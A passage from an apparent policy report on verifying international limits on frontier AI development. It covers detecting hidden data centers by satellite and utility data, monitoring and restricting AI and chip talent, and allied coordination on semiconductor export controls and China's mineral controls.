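| Utility records | The size and steadiness of the load | The utility's, and usually the host state's |
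| Permits | Planned buildings, the number and size of backup generators | None if the authorities publish them, otherwise the host state's |
| Purchase and customs records | Who bought accelerators, and which country they entered | The supplier companies' or their governments' |
| Vibration and noise sensors | Whether heavy machinery is running nearby | Access to the surrounding area |

Satellites matter most when the host state will not cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Cooling towers have large round fans on top, while backup generators are thin rectangles without fans, set in rows along the building. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. These rules are not completely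 reliable, because some operators put chillers indoors, and substations in hot countries or in China are often indoors too.

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so photographing all of it once would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price. Analysts can save most of that by first looking for newly cleared land in free, coarser images. Epoch AI narrowed its search in a similar way in Mississippi, starting from news reports that placed Amazon data centers in Madison County. Its researchers then found the buildings by searching the county and comparing what they saw with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

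Ordinary images show equipment, but not whether it is on. The British company SatVu has released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to SatVu, as reported by DataCentreNews UK, the image distinguishes active parts of the site from dormant ones. The example also shows that a hot building full of computers may not be doing any AI work.

Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Internet traffic is not much help, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building and little of it reaches an outside line. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has urged American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

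### What official energy reports leave out

The European Union has the broader reporting system. Under rules adopted in 2023 and 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have to report their energy use, floor area, water use and waste heat every year. That covers sites with as few as about 400 H100s. But the EU publishes only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The rules also exempt data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, and a government might well put a secret project in one of those. Operators don't have to report how many accelerators they have or what they use them for.

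American federal statistics are less detailed. In its main annual survey, the Energy Information Administration asks utilities for their total sales to residential, commercial and industrial customers, so the results don't show how much electricity any one data center uses. In early 2024 the agency ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use in an emergency survey. After miners sued, the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It still identified, from other sources, 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts.

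The government's ENERGY STAR program publishes a list of 314 certified data centers. Owners apply voluntarily, and for security reasons the list gives only each center's state. PJM's registry of large loads should be more useful because it will identify individual sites, but it covers only one region and leaves out sites below 50 megawatts.

Even incomplete reports can expose a false declaration. If an operator reports 20 megawatts but a satellite image shows enough cooling equipment for 60, inspectors can ask the operator to explain the difference. The operator may be planning to expand, in which case a thermal image should show that most of the equipment is still idle.

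### Epoch AI's map of sites and owners

Outsiders can estimate a data center's computing power from its cooling equipment, as Google's site in Omaha shows. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow that implies almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI then subtracts the heat from other equipment to get the power used for computing, and infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

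Most estimates are less exact than this one. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that estimates of a site's computing power in megawatts are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of accelerators but have no obvious cooling fans outside. These methods can show that a large site exists, but they could easily fail to detect that a site declaring 100,000 accelerators held 140,000.

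Epoch AI's coverage of data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which it published in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI then estimated the world total at 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten apply that 15% to a later total of 20.2 million, although the 2.5 million H100-equivalents at those 13 sites would be only about 12% of it. Epoch AI estimated that it had mapped 44% of the world total in September 2026 and 46% on December 3, with a 90% range of 30% to 79% for the December estimate. Its database now has 96 sites.

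Most of these sites belong to companies with little reason to hide them, and many of the companies announced them. When the database had 86 sites, only three were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of around 78,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's. Open sources can therefore reveal a Chinese site large enough to train a frontier model, but nobody knows how many others they have missed.

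Researchers can trace far more computing power to an owner than to a building. They used chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the total and Chinese companies just over 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten refer to the H100-equivalents as chips, but the number of physical chips is different.

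Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster that size would nearly match Colossus 2, so the limit rules out very little. It may also be too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and could still count secretly resold accelerators as the original buyer's. In October 2026 Epoch AI began using customs records to estimate which countries the chips enter, as its *Geopolitics of AI* describes. That could reveal a mismatch between a buyer's declared sites and its shipments, but customs records won't show chips that smugglers mislabeled.

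### How small a site can an outsider find?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a failure rate. Software that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, but this result is also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the test, do not say how many such sites there were. If there were 20, for example, the software could have a true miss rate of nearly 14% and still find them all 5% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on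 this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

In July 2026 they estimated how well each method works at four sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Satellites | Aircraft | Utility records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large industrial equipment | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Work | Work | Partly work |
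| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents comes from the cooling. Computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs the kind of air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

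Deliberate concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The table suggests that satellites are better suited to finding frontier training sites than smaller projects. A single site with tens of thousands of accelerators is well within the range that satellites can find if nobody hides it. If better training methods let a developer do something dangerous with 1,000 accelerators, satellites would be close to useless for finding the site. More efficient chips make detection harder, because a site that draws less power needs less of the equipment that gives it away.

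### False leads and a second signal

Suppose investigators have 1,000 candidate sites, and one of them is an undeclared AI data center. Their method flags 90% of real AI sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false leads

Even if the method flags the right site, it is one of about 51. A second signal with the same error rates helps a great deal, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

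| Signals that must agree | Chance of flagging the real site | Expected false leads | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 50 | 2% |
| Two | 81% | 2.5 | 24% |
| Three | 73% | 0.1 | 85% |

Each additional requirement also raises the chance of missing the real site, from 10% with one signal to 27% with three. Investigators who followed up a site when either of two signals flagged it would miss only 1% of real sites but would have about 97 false leads. That many false leads may be acceptable if following up means buying another satellite image, but much less so if it means demanding entry to 97 buildings in a rival's territory.

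The smaller the sites investigators are looking for, the more candidates there are. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. For sites above 10 megawatts, 1,000 candidates is therefore plausible, not counting factories. A commercial database, described in Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*, lists more than 13,000 data centers of all kinds. With a 5% false-alarm rate, searching them all would produce about 650 false leads.

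Real signals are seldom fully independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and utility records as independent, but a refrigerated warehouse could look like a data center in both because it has a lot of cooling equipment and a steady load. If sites that wrongly trigger the first signal have a 40% chance of triggering the second, 20 false leads remain, instead of the 2.5 expected if the signals were independent. Load, cooling equipment and heat all reflect how much electricity a site uses, so adding heat to the other two reveals little more about the site's purpose.

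Investigators cannot identify an AI data center from a steady load alone, because Bitcoin mines, aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night. AI sites are not perfectly steady either, since their average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Large training runs cause sharp swings within seconds that a smelter would be unlikely to match, but a utility's hourly readings average them out. To detect the swings, an investigator would need a fast meter at the site, and therefore the host state's consent. Many operators also install equipment to smooth out the swings, which benefits both the grid and the operators.

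The most useful second signal is one that doesn't depend on electricity, such as a record of accelerators shipped to the site's owner. A bitcoin mine and an AI data center may look the same from above, but their owners buy different chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to methods such as interviewing staff or attaching monitoring devices to the chips. Those methods require a known site, which images can help find. If there is no record of accelerators shipped to the owner but the building still looks like an AI data center, someone will have to go inside and look at the servers.

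## Monitoring and restricting specialized talent

A government could learn about a secret AI project from its staff, who know what is inside the hidden data center, or slow the project by keeping experts from joining. Two groups of experts matter. Engineers who make chips, memory and lithography tools know how to get good results from particular machines. Researchers at the leading AI companies know how to make models more capable, and need little equipment besides computers.

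### How many specialists there are

Most of the available counts appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and all of them are rough:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds, perhaps under 150 | Common belief in the industry, and a 2025 remark by the head of an Amazon AI lab |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors listed for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
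| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip and equipment companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' headcounts, which total 896,000 |

The last figure is far too high as a count of specialists, because Samsung and Huawei make up more than half of it and many of their employees make phones and other products. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Nobody seems to have published a count of the engineers who can stack high-bandwidth memory or recalibrate an immersion machine, so a government that wanted to restrict them would first have to identify them.

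Of the 2,708 listed contributors, 2,164 worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 544 on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Even if the total were 5,000 and all the unlisted contributors worked for American companies, Chinese companies would still employ about 11% of the total.

Many researchers at American companies also come from China. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that by some metrics nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. It uses data from the think tank MacroPolo, which classified authors of papers at a leading conference by the country of their first degree. This measures where people studied, not their citizenship, and conference authors do not necessarily build frontier models. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 42% of the top tier worked in the United States and 28% in China.

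Most Chinese researchers who move to the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. The best-known figure for chip engineers is older and less reliable. In 2019 a Taiwanese magazine estimated that more than 3,000 had left Taiwan for mainland Chinese companies, nearly a tenth of Taiwan's chip research engineers.

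### Restrictions on chip engineers

The US-persons rule of October 2022 meant that Americans working at advanced Chinese chip factories had to leave their jobs or risk legal penalties. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. The flash-memory maker YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, and the toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop work. A year later BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule then applied mainly to those employed by Chinese companies.

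No public count of the departures exists, but the companies recovered. Revenue at the toolmaker AMEC nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, and its founder, Gerald Yin, had given up his American nationality for Chinese nationality by 2025. The United States restricted equipment at the same time, so the effect of losing the people is hard to isolate. The departures were probably a one-time disruption, because an engineer who leaves has usually trained colleagues who stay.

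South Korea prosecutes people who take memory technology abroad. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing a DRAM process to CXMT, which he had joined in 2016. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people over a newer process. They allege that one engineer copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which download-monitoring software would not have detected.

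Long prison sentences may deter other engineers, but nobody can count those who turned down an offer because of them. The 2025 sentence came about nine years after the manager changed jobs, and by then CXMT was already selling DRAM in volume.

Taiwanese investigators have concentrated on recruiters. In March 2025 they said that 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, had recruited engineers illegally, and that some of the companies had used front companies to hide their Chinese ownership. Investigators had opened more than 100 illegal recruitment cases since late 2020. The total shows that recruitment continued despite the law, but not whether it was growing.

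Non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set period, only delay such moves. In 2024 a Seoul court stopped a former SK Hynix memory researcher from working for Micron, but the two-year clause had only about five months left. Taiwan's courts barred Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Two years later he became co-chief executive of SMIC, which went on to make 7-nanometer chips under him. California, where many frontier researchers work, doesn't enforce such clauses.

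### Travel limits and visas for AI researchers

Earlier in 2026, China began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of the Bloomberg story, this is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted expert's family. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026), another summary, adds that Beijing plans to lengthen the list of people covered. Both summaries depend on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

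Since September 15, China has been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). People who commit crimes abroad that harm national security face exit bans of six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the measures would not affect ordinary travelers. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes that similar limits have long applied to senior officials and state executives with access to secrets.

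These limits can keep people in China, but they may also discourage those abroad from returning. A Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose the right to travel has less reason to go home. Bloomberg made the related point that young specialists may leave before they become important enough to restrict.

The United States can make the opposite mistake by turning people away. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies responded to earlier H-1B limits by hiring more people abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. In the best-known expulsion, American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, of communist ties. They held him under partial house arrest for five years and let him go to China in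 1955, where he led the country's missile program.

### Registers, interviews and whistleblowers

An agreement to limit AI research would need a way to check what researchers are doing. *An International Agreement* proposes that each country set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work is close to the forbidden topics. An international body would monitor where these people work, interview them, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations.

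This would require a register in which each researcher reported an employer and a general field of work. Inspectors would follow up on anyone who changed jobs without a clear explanation. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that leading AI labs kept 64% to 80% of their new hires for two years, which implies that 10–20% left each year. At that rate, 5,000 researchers would make 500 to 1,000 moves a year, a workload that looks manageable but not trivial. A secret program that hired 50 of these researchers would be easy to miss unless inspectors checked nearly every move.

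Interviews can reveal more than a register because people may disclose something by accident. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to a narrow, agreed list so that inspectors don't learn trade secrets. An official from the researcher's own government might also sit in to prevent misconduct, which would protect the researcher from the inspectors but make it much harder for the researcher to admit anything.

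Lie detectors would not solve this. In an example from the US National Research Council, a polygraph test that caught 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that even weak signals could show inspectors where to look next. Using polygraphs this way is reasonable only if failing the test has no other consequences.

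Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. One model is the American program that gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *An International Agreement* would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families and treat retaliation as a violation in its own right. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready in under a year, much sooner than most technical methods.

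China's travel limits would undermine the offer of asylum. A researcher who needs permission to take a spouse and children abroad can't easily accept asylum, and has to consider what would happen to relatives who stayed behind. An agreement with China would therefore have to reverse this policy and guarantee the people on the register the right to travel.

Paying researchers may work better than monitoring them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center funded peaceful work for weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. In a survey of about 600 Russian scientists, a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing. AI researchers cost far more, but paying 5,000 of them $500,000 each per year would cost $2.5 billion annually, about 5% of what the four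 leading chip designers spent on components in 2025.

### Could a secret program recruit unnoticed?

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret program without being noticed, because so few people can advance the frontier. The Manhattan Project partly supports this. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The project also led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But most leaks never reached an enemy, and although Soviet spies infiltrated the project, Germany never learned how large it was.

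The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer comparison, because it violated a treaty. Its main organization, Biopreparat, employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian drug research. Western governments had suspicions but learned its true scale only in 1989, about 15 years after it began, when the director of one of its institutes defected.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If each person has the same yearly chance p of exposing a program, and n people work on it for t years, then:

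chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over those 15 years. One decisive defection in 225,000 person-years gives a value of p far below the 0.1% that might seem cautious for a freer country:

| Staff | Exposed within 3 years if p is 0.1% | Exposed within 3 years at Biopreparat's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 45% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 2.6% |

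One case can't establish a rate, and most of Biopreparat's staff knew only a small part of what it did. Even if only a tenth of them knew enough to expose it, a program of 200 people would have about a 3% chance of being exposed. The columns differ because of how much staff fear their government and whether they can leave the country, so whistleblower protection and freedom to travel could matter more than the size of the program.

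A government may not have to recruit anyone, because it could tell an existing company team to continue its work in secret. Everyone on the register would still have the same employer. Scher points out that AI research also leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons program, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that small sites employ fewer people and so attract less attention. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for a country that, unlike China, has few frontier researchers and would have to hire them from abroad.

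Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, but if it held for a group of 5,000 people, 50 to 500 would remain, about as many as the industry considers critical. Many of those remaining would probably be less capable, though a state program could choose the best.

### Knowledge that spreads by teaching

Talent is a weak control point by the tests of concentration and substitution. The United States and China have authority over most of the companies that employ frontier researchers, and neither can stop the other from employing its own citizens. RAND points out that algorithmic insights are harder to protect than a model's weights because they exist partly as human knowledge and can leak through conversation. One engineer can also pass that knowledge on to a whole department, unlike a memory stack, which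 can go into only one accelerator.

China can also train its own researchers. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek researchers found that more than half had never left China to study or work. A ban on hiring Americans or on studying in the United States would have had little direct effect on them.

Chip engineers are somewhat harder to replace, because much of their skill comes from years of practice on specific machines. A new engineer can learn a memory process from a notebook, but raising its yield takes thousands of wafers and access to the right tools. Restrictions on engineers therefore work best when equipment is restricted too, because otherwise a company's own staff can learn by trial and error, as CXMT's are doing.

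Talent does better on observability. A government can often identify experts without anyone's permission, because researchers publish, attend conferences and tell former colleagues where they work. Finding out what they are working on is much harder.

### Liberty, discrimination and openness

A register would put people under surveillance because of what they know, even if they had done nothing wrong. Millions of Americans accept monitoring for a security clearance, but they apply for it, whereas a researcher could be registered for choosing an ordinary career. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such systems for political repression. *An International Agreement* argues that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to liberty, and proposes narrow powers under multilateral control. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence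 is likely soon. A stronger safeguard would be to record employers and fields of work but not private messages, and to delete the records of people who leave the field.

Rules based on foreign ties can discriminate even if they never mention ethnicity, and they would affect Chinese researchers most because so many leading researchers come from China. After a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, 61% of about 1,300 surveyed scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said they had thought about leaving the country. Governments could reduce the harm by applying the same rules to everyone in a given job. That would also catch more violations, since people of any background can sell secrets, but it would not help someone whose visa depends on nationality.

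Scientists would also lose some freedom to publish. Scher's list includes review of research plans and of papers before publication. American law offers a precedent by treating nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1975, biologists at a conference at Asilomar voluntarily agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. *An International Agreement* would not restrict research on uses such as medicine. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a better training method for medical models may work just as well for general ones.

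### When AI does the research

These measures all depend on AI research needing people, and it needs fewer of them each year. The evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much of the work still depends on Anthropic's staff.

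Faster progress doesn't mean a company could dismiss half its researchers. But if AI let 15 people do the work of 150, the chance of exposure within three years would fall from 36% to about 4% at the 0.1% rate from the earlier table, and the program would need to recruit very few people.

Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. At that point, according to Scher, a secret project would need only computing power. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, but testing ideas at full scale takes far more, which gives inspectors a better chance of finding the chips. Inspectors could also check the AI systems running on declared chips for forbidden research. This would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but it would miss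 research on chips they didn't know about.

Scher expected in June 2026 that AI would take over much of the work within several years, and negotiating a treaty and building a register could take as long. Whistleblower protection is worth setting up first, because it is quick and even an automated project needs someone to install the chips and keep them running. Control over chip engineers should stay useful for longer. AI can help them design chips and analyze test results, but a factory still needs people who can repair its machines and work out why a batch of wafers failed.

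## Keeping supplier countries aligned and absorbing retaliation

American rules on memory or chipmaking tools affect companies in South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. Their governments may not want to lose sales to China or face Chinese retaliation. Washington can try to persuade these governments, compel their companies to comply, or act alone and accept gaps in the controls.

### Why one government is rarely enough

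Five toolmakers in three countries hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. The rest of the supply chain adds at least two more governments:

| Government | What its companies supply | Main alternative outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | Nikon of Japan, for immersion only |
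| Japan | Coating, cleaning, etching and deposition tools, substrate film | American toolmakers, for etching and deposition |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron |
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic dies and packaging | Samsung, Intel and Chinese companies |
| United States | Chip design, design software, many tools, parts inside foreign tools | Japanese toolmakers |

A chip factory needs every kind of tool, so a country that is the only source of one kind can stop new factories by itself. The Dutch government can do this for the most advanced chips by blocking exports of EUV machines. Both American and Japanese companies make etching and deposition tools, so a ban on those needs both governments to take part. CSIS adds that South Korean companies could supply substitutes for some deposition tools, and that Singapore, Malaysia and Israel also have important equipment industries.

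Each government that joins the controls is one more that might withdraw. If five governments each had a 90% chance of keeping their controls for a year, and decided independently, the chance that all five would keep them is 59%. In practice their decisions affect one another, because a government that sees a competitor's companies selling to China has more reason to let its own companies do the same.

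Japan and the Netherlands restrict many of the same tools as the United States, but McGuire finds that they still allow exports of less advanced tools to China's advanced factories and of components to Chinese toolmakers. Part of the reason may be legal. AI Frontiers notes that Japan has less power than the United States to restrict sales to particular companies.

The Netherlands and Japan can control some goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries. The Dutch licenses for immersion machines and Japan's controls on 23 types of chip equipment both began in 2023 as national measures. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* therefore overstates the limit when it says that neither country can control goods outside the arrangement.

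### How American law reaches a foreign machine

In most cases, a foreign product with American parts falls under American export rules only if those parts make up more than 25% of its value. The December 2024 rule removed that minimum for many chipmaking tools that contain an American chip.

The rule also counts foreign chips made with American equipment, so a South Korean deposition machine controlled by a TSMC chip can need an American license even if it has no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to treat any chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. One version of the rule covers the most advanced tools sent anywhere in China, while another covers a longer list of tools but only for certain companies on the Entity List.

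The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. For the most advanced tools, the exemption depends mainly on where the exporter is. ASML can ship from the Netherlands under Dutch rules alone, but would need an American license to ship the same machine from Singapore. ASML therefore has less reason to move abroad, as it threatened to do in early 2024.

BIS justified the exemptions partly by saying that these governments can control the tools themselves. The exemptions also followed a failed threat in the summer of 2024, when American officials warned Japan and the Netherlands that they might restrict the two countries' companies directly. Both governments considered this a drastic overreach and showed little interest in matching the American plans before President Trump took office, according to *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins,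 2024).

South Korea and Taiwan did not get exemptions. Officials told CSIS they hoped the prospect of an exemption would persuade South Korea to adopt matching controls. But South Korea might prefer to stay subject to the U.S. rule, because it could then tell Beijing it had no choice.

McGuire would suspend the exemptions until allies match the American controls, while AI Frontiers would revoke Japan's exemption only as a last resort. The threat is serious because advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American companies make. But an allied government could forbid its companies to comply, as the European Union does with some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It could also stop providing the shipping records and customs checks that American officials need to find diverted machines. The Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act shows that allied resistance is already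 strong.

### Japan and the missing CXMT listing

BIS considered putting CXMT on the Entity List in December 2024 but left it off. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* relays a South China Morning Post report that this was partly due to Japanese influence. Tokyo Electron, a major supplier to CXMT, got 45% of its revenue from China in the half-year before the decision.

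Hawkins and later Bloomberg reports support the claim that officials considered CXMT for the US entity list and then dropped it. The evidence for Japan's role is weaker, because DIGITIMES's *Japanese intervention reportedly keeps China's CXMT off US entity list* attributes the claim to sources in China's supply chain, who may have had no direct knowledge of talks between Tokyo and Washington. American toolmakers had also spent months lobbying against new restrictions on Huawei's suppliers, so Japan may have been only one of several influences.

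Because Japan was exempt from the new rule, a listing would not automatically have stopped Tokyo Electron's sales from Japan. It could still have reduced those sales, because a factory that can't buy American etching tools may have little use for the Japanese machines that work alongside them. Washington would probably also have pressed Japan to match the listing.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department was again considering restrictions on CXMT, according to TrendForce. AI Frontiers suggests that officials shelved the idea to protect trade talks with China. If so, China's objections spared CXMT this time, as an ally's had before.

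### Controls that Washington traded away

In late May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell to China. Together they had about three-quarters of the world market, and nobody can lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand. The US government withdrew the restrictions in early July, as part of a deal in which China promised to approve more rare-earth exports.

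The restrictions lasted only about six weeks, and many Chinese designers already had working copies of the software, so the episode doesn't show how well they could have managed without it. A longer ban would have affected more of them as their licenses expired, because the Bureau of Industry and Security controls the keys that renew software in the same way as the software itself. Users could have turned to pirated copies or less capable Chinese programs. The suppliers still lost some business, and Synopsys said in September that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China.

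That month BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Stakes were added together, so the rule covered a business owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. This made it harder to buy through unlisted subsidiaries, though an owner could still escape the rule by cutting its stake to 49%.

The Netherlands was the first country to suffer major consequences. Partly because of American pressure related to the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking chip exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in China. The shortage contributed to shutdowns at Honda's factories in Mexico, according to CSIS.

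On November 10, 2025, about six weeks after publishing the rule, the United States suspended it for a year as part of a truce it negotiated with China. By then, an ally had already faced retaliation over the rule. Other governments may reasonably ask for guarantees before they take similar risks.

When the year ended, neither side restored its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until January 10, 2027, so subsidiaries of listed companies remain outside the restrictions unless they are listed themselves or another control applies. China extended its pause on a set of rare-earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

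The truce has not prevented all new controls. The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day and were friendly in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later China extended another of its suspensions, so it evidently did not treat the new rule as a reason to end the truce.

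### China's leverage over minerals

China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and refines most of its rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and other products. It has built up its controls in stages:

| Chinese control | Terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, 2023 | Exports to any country need a license | In force |
| American military, December 2024 | No exports of dual-use goods to military users or for military purposes | In force |
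| Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | Refusal in principle for exports to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Seven rare earths and related magnets, April 2025 | Exports to any country need a license | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | More metals and technologies, and some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

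China announced the December 2024 ban in retaliation for American controls on memory and tools (Holland & Knight, 2024). *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) gives the terms of the partial suspension, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) confirms that the military ban still applies. Under the suspension, ordinary American buyers still need a license but again have a chance of getting one.

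China's October 2025 controls resembled the American foreign direct product rule. They would have required a Chinese license to sell some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, even when the sale was between two other countries. China would also have reviewed applications involving the most advanced chips case by case.

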